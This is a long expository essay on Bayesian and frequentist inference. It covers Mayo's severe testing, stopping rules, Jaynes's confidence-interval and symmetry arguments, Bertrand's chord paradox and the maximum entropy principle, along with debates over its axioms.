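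Mayo's case against the likelihood principle centres on this. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have given a result that fits the claim less well if the claim were false. Suppose 100 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, have an average of 0.2. If the true effect were zero, the average would have been smaller than this with probability 0.98, so "the effect is above zero" has passed a severe test. If the true effect were 0.2, that probability would be only 0.5, so the same data are poor evidence for "the effect is above 0.2". A Bayesian with a flat prior for the effect would get the same numbers as posterior probabilities.

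The two accounts disagree when the researcher keeps measuring until her average lies two standard errors above zero. She was then bound to get such a result even if there was no effect, so in Mayo's view "the effect is above zero" has passed no test. The Bayesian's posterior is the same as if she had fixed the number of measurements in advance. Mayo's approach also handles telepathy without a prior. Soal's trials were a severe test for luck but not for cheating, so they are no evidence that nobody cheated.

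Bayesians have a good answer when the hypothesis being tested has a positive prior. Suppose H₀ is true, and a researcher collects data until the likelihood ratio favors a rival hypothesis H₁ by at least 20 to 1. Each sequence of data D that reaches this ratio satisfies P(D|H₀) ≤ P(D|H₁)/20. Because she stops the first time she reaches it, these sequences are mutually exclusive. Their probabilities under H₁ therefore add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under H₀ to at most 1/20. So she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the ratio, however long she continues.

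The flat prior lacks this protection because it gives probability zero to an effect of exactly zero. The patient researcher can make sure that her 95% Bayesian interval excludes zero even when the true effect is zero. A Bayesian can reply that anyone who takes "no effect" seriously should give it a positive probability. That is sound advice, but many Bayesian analyses use flat priors for convenience, and Mayo's warning is justified for them. Bayesians and frequentists do agree that concealing experiments changes the evidence. If a researcher runs ten experiments and reports only the best, the datum is "this is the best of ten", and its likelihood differs from that of a single experiment.

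### An interval where the parameter cannot be

A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 90% of repeated uses, whatever that value is. In a 1976 paper, Jaynes gave an example meant to discredit the idea. A chemical protects a device from failure until it runs out at time θ. After that, the remaining time to failure is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, and the task is to estimate θ.

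The average failure time exceeds θ by one hour in the long run, so 14 − 1 = 13 hours is an unbiased estimate of θ. In 90% of samples of three, the average exceeds θ by between 0.147 and 1.826 hours. Subtracting these from 14 gives a 90% confidence interval from about 12.17 to 13.85. (Jaynes printed 12.15 to 13.83, apparently an arithmetic slip.) But one device failed at 12 hours, so θ cannot be more than 12, and every value in the interval is impossible.

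In *How long will my machine last?*, Bowen (2023) works through the Bayesian solution, including the intermediate steps Jaynes left out. The likelihood is proportional to e^(3θ) for θ up to 12 hours and zero beyond. With a flat prior, the posterior density is 3e^(3(θ − 12)), and its shortest 90% interval runs from 11.23 to 12 hours.

A frequentist can correctly say that the procedure is still right 90% of the time and that this sample belongs to the other 10%, but anyone can see the latter by looking at the sample. On the forum Hacker News, spider-mario compares the interval to a medical test. If a disease is rare, a test that gives correct results for 90% of people may still be wrong about most of those who test positive.

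The better reply is that Jaynes's frequentist chose a bad procedure. By averaging the failure times, she discarded the most important fact, the time of the first failure. The three times lie a total of 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 hours above the earliest one. When this spread exceeds about 5.5 hours, as it does in some 3% of samples, her interval is certain to miss θ. When it is close to half an hour, the interval contains θ about 99% of the time. Since the distribution of the spread does not depend on θ, a frequentist who follows Ronald Fisher would judge the procedure only by its success among samples with the same spread. In 90% of those samples, the first failure comes within 0.77 hours of θ, which gives an interval from 11.23 to 12, the same as the Bayesian one.

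Jaynes acknowledged that the intervals agree once the frequentist bases the interval on the first failure. His example still refutes the view that correct long-run coverage is enough to make an interval reasonable. The astrophysicist Loredo groups this problem with stopping rules and argues that in both cases averages over other possible samples are irrelevant to the sample in hand.

An interval's stated confidence level can also be too low. In an example by Teddy Seidenfeld, a quantity X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and θ. When X is 10, the best two-sided 95% interval for θ runs from 10 to 200. Someone who also knows that θ is at most 15 can be certain that this interval contains it, despite the stated 95%. *In Defense of Neyman-Pearson Theory* (Mayo 1981) replies that frequentist theory need not recommend a two-sided interval once θ has an upper limit. A frequentist can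 choose a better interval, but she has to notice the problem first, whereas a Bayesian who puts the limit into the prior gets an interval that stays within it.

The agreement over the failing devices has a general explanation. Podobnik and Živko argue that inferences which strictly obey Jaynes's desiderata also have the right long-run frequencies, provided that the unknown only shifts the distribution of the data, as θ does, or that the problem can be restated in that form. Counting experiments, such as the one with nine heads and three tails, don't meet this condition.

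### A survey that defeats many priors

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a problem for which frequentists have a simple and reliable method, while a natural Bayesian analysis can go badly wrong. Researchers want to know what share of a population is ill. They know hundreds of facts about each person, so no two people have the same profile. Each person's chance of taking part in the survey depends on their profile, and the researchers know that chance because they designed the survey.

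For a small version, suppose that 500 people have a 90% chance of taking part and 100 of them are ill, while another 500 have a 10% chance and 400 of them are ill. Half the population is therefore ill. On average, the survey reaches 450 people from the first group, including 90 who are ill, and 50 from the second, including 40 who are ill. The raw rate of illness among participants is 130/500, or 26%. The frequentist instead counts each ill participant in inverse proportion to their chance of taking part:

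(90/0.9 + 40/0.1) / 1000 = 50%

This estimate is right on average whatever the pattern of illness, and its error shrinks reliably as the survey grows, as long as nobody's chance of taking part is too close to zero.

The chances of taking part are known, so they are the same under every hypothesis about illness and cancel from Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian can use them only through the prior. If she believes a person's chance of taking part is unrelated to being ill, she will ignore these chances, and her estimate may stay near 26%. Robins and Ritov proved that in the full problem, with its hundreds of facts, no method that ignores these chances can perform well for every possible pattern of illness.

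Bayesians such as the economist Christopher Sims have replied that she should treat the chance of taking part as one more fact about each person. She can then estimate the rate of illness separately for people with similar chances. In the small example, she would find rates of 20% and 80% and average them to 50%. Jaynes's rule that the robot use all its relevant evidence supports this approach. The reply works, and few people could honestly rule out a connection between illness and taking part in a health survey. But nobody can write down their real opinions about a function of hundreds of variables. Bayesians who choose a prior that is sensitive to these chances do so largely because they know from frequentist theory that it will perform well.

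### Checking the model

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi object to the picture of science as one long application of Bayes' theorem. They use Bayesian methods, but they think that good Bayesian statisticians mostly build a model, including a prior, work out what it implies, look for ways in which the data contradict it, and build a better one. Conditioning on data can shift probability among the hypotheses within a model, but it cannot reveal that all of them are false.

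The box of widgets illustrates their point. After fifty bad widgets, the robot with two hypotheses was practically certain of "1/3 defective". To check this conclusion, a statistician would use it to simulate new samples of fifty widgets and compare them with the real one. Almost all of them would contain between 7 and 27 bad widgets, and the probability of fifty is about 10⁻²⁴. She would conclude that the model was wrong and look for another explanation, such as a broken machine. Jaynes did the same when he saw that the robot's answer contradicted common sense, but the robot had no rule for adding a hypothesis.

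A Jaynesian can object that a small probability proves nothing by itself, since any particular sequence of good and bad widgets is extremely improbable, even the most ordinary. People count the bad widgets, and find fifty suspicious, because they already have some idea of a fault that would produce them. This is partly right, but the idea can be very vague. Someone who plots data against a model's predictions can often see a mismatch before she has any alternative with the definite likelihoods that Bayes' theorem needs. A reasoner who began with every possible hypothesis would never need such checks, but people cannot list hypotheses that they have not thought of.

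Such checks also violate the likelihood principle, since they depend on data that could have occurred but didn't. Gelman and Shalizi accept this because they use the checks to find faults in models, not to assign probabilities to those models.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Bayarri and Berger (2003) wrote that the fight over methods had become "considerably muted", although the philosophical dispute was far from over. That description still fits. The Particle Data Group (2026), a standard reference for physicists, covers both Bayesian credible intervals and frequentist confidence intervals. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. In its 2010 guidance on medical devices, the agency had already asked companies using Bayesian designs to calculate how often those designs would lead to approval of a device that didn't work.

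*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, bears on the dispute over stopping rules. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The simplest example is a likelihood ratio against a single precise hypothesis. With suitable sequences of e-values, researchers can check their data as often as they like and stop at any time, and the chance of ever reaching 20 against a true hypothesis is still at most 5%. This gives frequentists the freedom to stop that Bayesians had always claimed, along with the guarantee against error that Mayo demands. However, an e-value usually needs more data to reach the same threshold than a p-value from an experiment of fixed size. A Bayesian's likelihood ratio also loses the guarantee in some problems where the hypothesis under test leaves a quantity unspecified and she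 averages over it with a prior.

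## Equal probabilities from symmetry

Many disputes about Bayesian methods concern where the prior comes from. Jaynes held that the reasoner's information determines it, and he proved this for the simplest kind of problem by swapping labels.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose that one of three identical envelopes contains a cheque. Someone sticks the labels 1, 2 and 3 on them, and the robot has to say how probable each envelope is. Now suppose that someone exchanges labels 1 and 2. Jaynes separated two ways in which the old problem and the new one are related:

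- The envelope that was number 2 is now number 1. It is the same envelope, so its probability must stay the same. This holds whatever the robot knows, even if it saw someone put the cheque inside.
- If the robot's information does not distinguish the envelopes, the two problems look exactly alike to it, labels included. Desideratum IIIc then requires it to give "number 1" the same probability in both.

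Together, these imply that envelopes 1 and 2 were equally probable in the old problem. The same argument applies to every other pair, and since the three probabilities add up to 1, each must be 1/3. With n possibilities, each has probability 1/n. Jaynes followed Keynes in calling this the principle of indifference. A robot that gave any other values could exchange the labels and would then assign different probabilities in the same state of knowledge.

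Jaynes also concluded from this result that "it is p that is rigidly fixed by the data, not x", where p is the probability and x is the plausibility the robot stores. Someone who knows only that a robot has the same information about each of ten balls can work out that each has probability 1/10, but would have to ask the designer which scale the robot uses to work out the number it has stored. From then on, Jaynes dropped x from the theory. The contrast between p and x is less deep than it sounds, because symmetry makes the ten stored numbers equal on any scale, and the sum rule then makes each probability 1/10.

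The argument also assumes that someone has already divided the possibilities. Keynes had shown that the choice of division matters. If I know nothing about where a man lives, France seems as likely as Great Britain, and as likely as Ireland. But France also seems as likely as the British Isles, which contain both. Jaynes's version avoids this contradiction because, for a robot that knows the British Isles contain two countries, swapping "British Isles" and "France" changes its state of knowledge. But the robot still needs a list of countries to start from. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues more generally that even when a problem comes with a finite list of outcomes, that list may not be the right one for applying indifference. Van Horn's counting theorem has the same limit, since two reasonable descriptions of one urn led to different probabilities.

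### Quantities that vary continuously

A length can take infinitely many values, so its probabilities can't be found by counting cases. Spreading the probability evenly doesn't settle them either, because the answer depends on which quantity it is spread over. Van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm and asked for the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. An even spread over edge lengths gives 1/2, over face areas 1/4, and over volumes 1/8.

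In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes tried to find the right spread by extending the argument about labels. He looked for changes in the description of a problem other than exchanging names, such as a change of units, that would leave an ignorant person exactly as ignorant as before. A set of such changes is called a transformation group.

Take the typical error σ of an unfamiliar instrument. It is a scale parameter, which means that it stretches or shrinks the distribution of the readings. One observer measures in some unit and has a prior density f(σ). Another uses a unit a times smaller, so that every error is a times larger, and has a prior density g. If the two describe the same state of knowledge, they must give the same probability to the same range of errors, so

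f(σ) = a g(aσ)

The factor a appears because a range that is one unit wide for the first observer is a units wide for the second. If neither has any idea of the absolute scale, they are in the same position, and f and g must be the same function:

f(σ) = a f(aσ)

Setting σ to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. The density is therefore proportional to 1/σ, which makes an error between 1 and 10 units as probable as one between 10 and 100. A location parameter, such as the true value the instrument measures, shifts the distribution of readings without stretching it. Moving the zero point by b requires f(μ) = f(μ + b), so the density is flat.

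Neither density integrates to a finite value over an unlimited range. Jaynes regarded both as idealisations, because nobody would think a problem stayed the same if it were shifted from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula.

When both μ and σ are unknown, the prior depends on which transformations are required to leave it unchanged. Jaynes used transformations that shift the true value and rescale the errors around it, and obtained a joint density proportional to 1/σ. But converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit rescales the true value as well as the errors, and requiring the prior to be unchanged by that conversion gives 1/σ². Suppose three readings are 9, 10 and 11, with bell-shaped errors. The central 95% interval for the true value runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 with Jaynes's prior, and from about 8.5 to 11.5 with 1/σ². Both requirements seem reasonable for someone ignorant of location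 and scale, but no density satisfies both.

Jeffreys had already found a rule that gives equivalent priors however the parameters are written. For a single unknown, the prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish neighbouring values. The version for several unknowns gives 1/σ² when location and scale are both unknown, but Jeffreys preferred 1/σ in that case.

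A coin with an unknown chance h of landing heads shows how far reasonable definitions of ignorance can diverge:

| Prior density proportional to | Source | Probability of a second head after one head in one toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laplace's even spread | 2/3 |
| 1/√(h(1 − h)) | Jeffreys's rule | 3/4 |
| 1/(h(1 − h)) | Jaynes's transformation group | 1, as a limit |

Jaynes reached his version by imagining a crowd that conflicting propaganda has left with every possible opinion about h. Everyone then hears the same evidence and multiplies their odds by the same factor. He called the crowd completely ignorant if this leaves the overall distribution of opinion unchanged. Multiplying the odds shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the distribution must be flat in the log odds, which gives the density in the last row.

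Jaynes defended the result with the example of an unlabelled jar in a chemistry laboratory. If one small sample of the contents dissolves in water, a chemist concludes that the rest will too, whereas Laplace's prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. Jaynes thought Laplace's prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, while his own suits someone who doesn't know even that. He also admitted that "complete ignorance" is too vague to yield any prior until someone specifies which changes leave the problem the same. This requirement is sensible, but it makes the prior depend on a choice that a person who knows nothing has no obvious basis for making.

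### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 Bertrand asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside. In a circle of radius 1, a chord is longer than the side if its midpoint lies less than 1/2 from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

- **1/3.** Choose the ends at random on the circumference. If one end is a corner of the triangle, the three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is long when its other end falls on the arc opposite.
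- **1/2.** Choose the midpoint at random along a radius. It falls in the inner half of the radius half the time.
- **1/4.** Choose the midpoint at random inside the circle. The inner circle of radius 1/2 has a quarter of the area.

Most writers concluded that the question was badly posed, but Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that it has a single answer. He imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The question does not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so if there is a definite answer, it cannot depend on any of these.

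Because rotating the circle makes no difference, only the distance r from the centre to the chord's midpoint matters. Let G(r) be the probability that this distance is less than r in a circle of radius 1. A straw that crosses a smaller concentric circle of radius a makes a chord in both circles. If size makes no difference, the chords in the smaller circle must follow the same law, so G(ar)/G(a) = G(r). This requires G(r) = r^q for some positive q. The method of random ends fails this test because giving long chords a probability of 1/3 in one circle implies a probability of about 0.48 in a concentric circle half the size.

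The other two methods correspond to q = 1 and q = 2. We can choose between them by requiring that the probabilities stay the same when the circle is moved. A small move changes the distance from the centre by the same amount for all straws that lie in the same direction, so distances must be evenly spread. This means that q = 1, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, stood and tossed broom straws at a circle five inches across. The lengths of 128 chords agreed closely with the predicted distribution. Jaynes expected this agreement because anyone who cannot reliably hit the circle certainly lacks the skill to produce one pattern of chords on it and a different pattern on a circle an inch away. He thought the old principle of indifference had failed because it compared events, which relies on intuition. He compared problems instead, and he believed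 that a problem's wording determines which others are equivalent to it.

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, distinguished two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to split the question into several that each have a definite answer. The other, which Jaynes tried, is to show that the original question already has a definite answer. Shackel objected that Jaynes had replaced the question with a different one, because Bertrand asked about chords in general, not about straws.

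In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) went further and derived all three answers from symmetry under rotation, scaling and translation. Suppose someone throws a dart with a straw attached and turns the straw until the dart marks the chord's midpoint. Moving the circle doesn't move the dart, so translation symmetry now requires the midpoints to be spread evenly over the circle's area, which gives 1/4. If someone instead chooses a point on the circumference and then uses a spinner to choose a direction, the same three symmetries give 1/3. Drory also stood a pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times and made 123 long chords, or 34%. If the answer were 1/2, about 181 long chords would be expected.

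Jaynes's defenders can point out that the dart thrower and the person with the spinner must know where the circle is, while someone tossing straws can ignore it. If we know that the lines fall without regard to the circle, 1/2 is the right answer. Henri Poincaré had derived the same distribution of lines from rotation and translation in 1912. But "a chord at random" does not include that information. We have to be given the procedure before we can use symmetry to turn our knowledge of it into probabilities. Drory recommends Jaynes's method for problems where the procedure is known.

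Later work supports the same conclusion. In the formal system of *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, and any answer from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends a proposal to average over every possible way of tossing an object. The average is 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles that mark the chord's ends and 1/4 for a pebble that marks its midpoint. But as *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) puts it, indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing", so the average is defined only after someone has decided which regions of the possibilities count as equal in size.

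Van Fraassen raised a broader objection, that no argument from symmetry can guarantee what nature will do. Jaynes agreed but thought such arguments had an impressive record. James Clerk Maxwell had correctly predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by judging which molecular motions were equally probable. Symmetry arguments have also failed. If two photons can each be in either of two states, treating the four obvious cases (which photon is in which state) as equally probable gives a probability of 1/2 that they share a state, but physicists find that 2/3 is correct. Jaynes would have blamed the statement of the problem for leaving out relevant physics. He may be right, but physicists learn what was missing only from the experiment.

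### Wine, water and ignorance

Richard von Mises, the leading frequentist of his day, described a glass containing between one and two times as much water as wine. How probable is it that there is at most 1.5 times as much water as wine? The ratio of water to wine lies between 1 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that range gives an answer of 1/2. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 1, and the same condition requires this ratio to be at least 2/3. Spreading probability evenly over this second range gives an answer of 2/3.

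Treating the ratio as a scale parameter removes this conflict, because a density of 1/r for a ratio gives the same density for its inverse. Both then give log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.585. But the share of water in the glass is just as natural a quantity, and an even spread over it gives 0.6. Knowing how someone mixed the drink would help. For example, if they added a random amount of water to a fixed amount of wine, it is natural to spread probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine.

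Jaynes conceded that he did not know how to apply his method here without ambiguity. He suggested that the problem might leave so much open that no distribution could respect every symmetry. This limits his claim, because it means that a robot can face a meaningful question without having a prior for it.

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, instead take the paradox as proof that relabelling does not always preserve uniform probabilities, and so that we should not expect it to. Exchanging the names of three envelopes leaves an even distribution unchanged, whereas replacing a ratio by its inverse makes it uneven, because it stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. Their reading removes the contradiction but does not settle which quantity should be uniformly distributed.

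Norton thinks ignorance should not be represented by probabilities at all. He notes in *Problems for Probability* that equal probabilities are reasonable for dice because we know that their makers shape them as perfect cubes and that players roll them vigorously. In his 2008 paper *Ignorance and Indifference*, he argued that someone who knew nothing at all would have no reason to believe A more than B, or "A or B" more than A, as long as all of them might be false. Probability cannot represent that state, because if A and B exclude each other and each has a positive probability, "A or B" must be more probable than either. Jaynes could reply that his robot is never that ignorant. It knows at least that "A or B" covers more cases than A, and when it doesn't know where something is, it still knows that the unknown quantity is a location. This is a good reply, but by making it Jaynes would give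 up any claim to derive probabilities from ignorance alone.

### Must two people with the same information agree?

Jaynes's basic requirement in 1968 was that anyone with the same prior information in two problems should assign the same prior probabilities in both. He thought this "psychologically impossible to quarrel with". He went on to conclude that two people with the same information must agree, and that anyone who disagrees with the robot violates a desideratum. He called probabilities objective in this sense.

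The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose one statistician always uses Laplace's prior for a coin's unknown chance of heads and another always uses Jeffreys's. After seeing a single head, the first gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the second gives 3/4. Each treats equivalent problems alike, so neither violates IIIc. The desideratum forces different people to agree only when symmetry leaves a single distribution, as it does for the three envelopes.

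Subjective Bayesians such as Savage and de Finetti can also accept equal probabilities for the envelopes, but they regard "my information does not distinguish them" as another personal judgement. Jaynes did not want personal judgements in statistics. He respected the opinion of an engineer who had calculated the stresses in a machine, but thought a statistician should use the calculations rather than the opinion.

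Subjectivists cannot fault the woman in the Sahara who is nearly certain that it will rain tomorrow, as long as her credences are coherent. An objective Bayesian can criticize her for ignoring what she knows about deserts, which seems right. But objective Bayesians have difficulty stating what a person knows. Jaynes limited his methods to "testable" information, meaning that any proposed distribution is definitely either consistent or inconsistent with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that it might be greater than 100" is not, even though it is relevant if Jones has good judgement.

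Much of what people know is like the remark about Jones. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may suspect an illness without being able to list the signs that prompted the suspicion. If a colleague with the same notes disagrees, an objective Bayesian can say that the two have different information because they have had different careers. But no two people have had the same experiences, so no disagreement could then count against the claim that information determines probabilities. If "information" means only what both doctors can write down, disagreement could count against the claim, but the coin and the chord show that what people write down often leaves more than one reasonable prior.

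## The principle of maximum entropy

Symmetry yields probabilities when nothing we know favours one possibility over another. Often, though, we know something that does, such as an average. Jaynes's standard example comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces it. Someone throws a die many times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

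The reported average of 4.5 rules out equal probabilities, but infinitely many other distributions have that average. The die might show four and five half the time each, or three, four, five and six a quarter of the time each. The online tutorial *maximum entropy* gives another example that Jaynes discussed, in which the probability of n spots is (12n − 7)/210, which rises in a straight line from one spot to six.

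Jaynes's rule was to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that satisfy the constraint, so as to conclude as little as possible from the information. *Why maximize entropy?* (TSILB, 1982) explains that "we don't want to jump to any conclusions". Choosing the distribution with only fours and fives would mean jumping to several, including that the die never shows a six, which the information does not state.

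### Shannon's measure of uncertainty

In 1948 Shannon looked for a measure, H, of how uncertain a probability distribution leaves someone about the outcome. He imposed three conditions. A small change in the probabilities must make only a small change in H. If all cases are equally probable, H must grow with their number. And if someone learns the outcome in two stages, H must equal the uncertainty about the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

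Let A(n) be the uncertainty about which of n equally probable cases is true. We can pick one of mn cases by first picking one of m groups and then one of its n members, so A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). The only increasing functions that turn products into sums are logarithms. With natural logarithms, A(n) = log n.

Unequal probabilities follow from the condition about stages. Suppose a friend rolls a fair die and first reveals only whether the result is "1 to 3", "4 or 5" or "6". These groups have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The total uncertainty is log 6, and after the friend's hint an average of (1/2) log 3 + (1/3) log 2 remains. The hint itself must account for the difference:

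H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = log 6 − (1/2) log 3 − (1/3) log 2 ≈ 1.011

The same calculation for groups of any size gives the general formula, H = −Σ p log p. H is zero when one case is certain and largest when all cases are equally probable.

Shannon's theorem determines the form of any measure of uncertainty that meets his conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to maximise that measure, so Jaynes and others looked for further arguments.

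### Solving the dice problem

Let xᵢ be the value of the quantity in case i, and F its known average. The standard way to maximise a function under constraints is Lagrange's, which adds a term with an adjustable multiplier for each constraint. Here we maximise

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ xᵢ − F)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero, so −log pᵢ − 1 − α + λxᵢ = 0. Every probability is therefore an exponential:

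pᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(λxᵢ)

Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier λ has to produce the right average, so the derivative of log Z with respect to λ must equal F. A second known average would add a second term to the exponent, with its own multiplier.

For the die, this means that each face is e^λ times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.371, so the factor is about 1.449. Z is then about 26.66, and a single spot has probability 1.449/26.66, or 0.054. Multiplying repeatedly by 1.449 gives the other five:

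| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fours and fives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Four highest faces | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |

The last row has the highest entropy of any distribution with an average of 4.5. To prove this, let p be that row and q any other distribution with the same average. Since log pᵢ = λxᵢ − log Z, the sum −Σ q log p depends on q only through its average, so it equals 1.614, the entropy of p. Subtracting the entropy of q leaves Σ q log(q/p), the relative entropy, which measures how far q departs from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q and p are the same, so q has lower entropy than p.

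If the reported average had been 3.5, λ = 0 would satisfy the constraint, and every face would have probability 1/6. The robot already expected that average, so the report would have added no information. Jaynes noted that redundant information always gets a multiplier of zero and so has no effect, and that contradictory information leaves the equations without a solution.

The story about the die gives the average of past throws, whereas the equations constrain the expected number of spots on the next throw. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that setting the two equal is only one of several ways to turn data into a constraint. Doing so is harmless after 10,000 throws but would be rash after ten, because a fair die averages 4.5 or more in about one in 25 runs of ten throws.

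### Counting arguments

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a way to justify the principle without mentioning uncertainty. *monkeys and multiplicity* (2013) retells it with a monkey that throws pebbles into a room full of buckets. Each bucket stands for a possibility and each pebble for a small, equal share of probability. Once all the pebbles have landed, we read off a distribution. If it violates the constraint, we empty the buckets and let the monkey try again.

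The most likely distribution to survive is the one that the pebbles can form in the most ways. With six pebbles and three buckets, there are 90 ways to get two in each bucket, 60 ways to get three, two and one in a given order, and only one way to get all six in the first. In general the number of ways is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … nₖ!)

For large N, (log W)/N approaches the entropy of the distribution, so the distribution that can be formed in the most ways has the largest entropy. The argument assumes that the buckets are equally easy to hit, which is the principle of indifference again. It also assumes that a reasoner should adopt the distribution that blind throwing is most likely to produce, and someone with other reasons to expect a particular kind of loading need not agree.

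Jaynes's concentration theorem applies to the frequencies in real throws. Suppose someone threw the die 1,000 times and the average was 4.5. Of all the sequences of 1,000 throws with that average, 95% have face frequencies whose entropy lies between 1.609 and the maximum of 1.614. Fewer than one in 10,000 have an entropy below 1.602. The straight line's entropy is 1.595, and only about one sequence in five million has an entropy that low or lower. For any number of throws N, 2N(H_max − H) follows the chi-squared distribution, here with four degrees of freedom, so the 95% range narrows in proportion to 1/N.

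These figures describe the die's probable behaviour only if every sequence with the right average is equally probable. That would be true if the die were fair and had averaged 4.5 by luck, but 1,000 throws of a fair die would almost never average 4.5, which is more than 18 standard deviations from the expected average. The die is surely loaded, and some kinds of loading favour sequences that make up only a small share of the count. Jaynes therefore claimed only that the maximum entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to appear if the analysis includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment.

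### Protection against the worst case

Flemming Topsøe in 1979, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid in 2004, justified the principle as a cautious strategy. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability for each face of the die and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability she gave to the face that comes up. She knows only that the die averages 4.5. If she announces the maximum entropy distribution, her expected penalty is 1.614 for any true probabilities with that average, because the penalty for each face is log Z − λx and only the average of x matters. No other announcement guarantees this, because its expected penalty would exceed 1.614 if the maximum entropy distribution were the true one.

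If she announces the straight line, her expected penalty may be lower than 1.614 on some dice, but it is 1.942 on a die that shows ones 30% of the time and sixes 70% of the time.

The result depends on the logarithmic penalty. Grünwald and Dawid showed that each way of scoring forecasts has its own version of entropy. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the cautious forecaster should minimise the sum of the squared probabilities, and for this die this gives exactly the straight line. Someone with no particular penalty in mind needs some other reason to prefer Shannon's entropy.

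### Consistency axioms and Uffink's criticism

In 1968 Jaynes thought it likely that someone could prove that no alternative to −p log p would work. John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered such a proof in 1980. Their four axioms apply to any method of turning constraints into probabilities and do not mention entropy. The method must give a single answer, and that answer must not depend on the choice of coordinates. *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) states the other two axioms as requirements that it should not matter whether one treats disjoint subsets of cases separately or together, or whether one handles "independent constraints related to independent systems" separately or jointly.

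The axiom about systems does most to single out the logarithm. Suppose each of two machines works on 80% of days, and the robot knows nothing else about them. Maximising entropy for the pair gives the same answer as multiplying their separate probabilities: both work with probability 0.64, and both fail with probability 0.04. A robot that minimised the sum of squares instead would assign 0.6 to both working, 0.2 to each machine working alone, and zero to both failing. It would be certain that when one machine breaks down the other works, although it has no information linking them.

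Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the uniqueness proofs either contain errors or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. If the robot knows that the machines are independent, it should of course get the same answer jointly and separately. But Shore and Johnson's proof also needs this agreement when the robot merely has no information about a connection. Once we limit the axiom to systems that are known to be independent, the remaining requirements allow a whole family of measures, the Rényi entropies:

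H_r = log(Σ p^r) / (1 − r)

Here r is a positive number, and Shannon's entropy is the limit as r approaches 1. Maximising H₂ means minimising the sum of the squares of the probabilities. So the part of the axioms that Uffink considers reasonable does not exclude the straight line for the die.

Jaynes would answer that a reasoner with no information about correlations should not assume any. That is a sensible default for machines in different cities. If the machines might share a power supply, 0.04 is hard to defend, because the information allows any probability of joint failure from 0 to 0.2. Van Horn's theorem includes a similar default, that information with no symbols in common is irrelevant.

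The dispute continues. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) found that Shore and Johnson's axioms admit a one-parameter class of entropies. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) replied that Rényi's entropies violate the two independence axioms, and the 2019 comment defended them. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, had argued that a method of inference must use the same entropy for every subject, and that only the logarithmic entropy then agrees with the law of large numbers. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds an axiom that a uniform distribution should reveal nothing about the parameter r, and concludes that Rényi's family is the viable one. For strongly correlated systems, *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises giving up Shannon's form.

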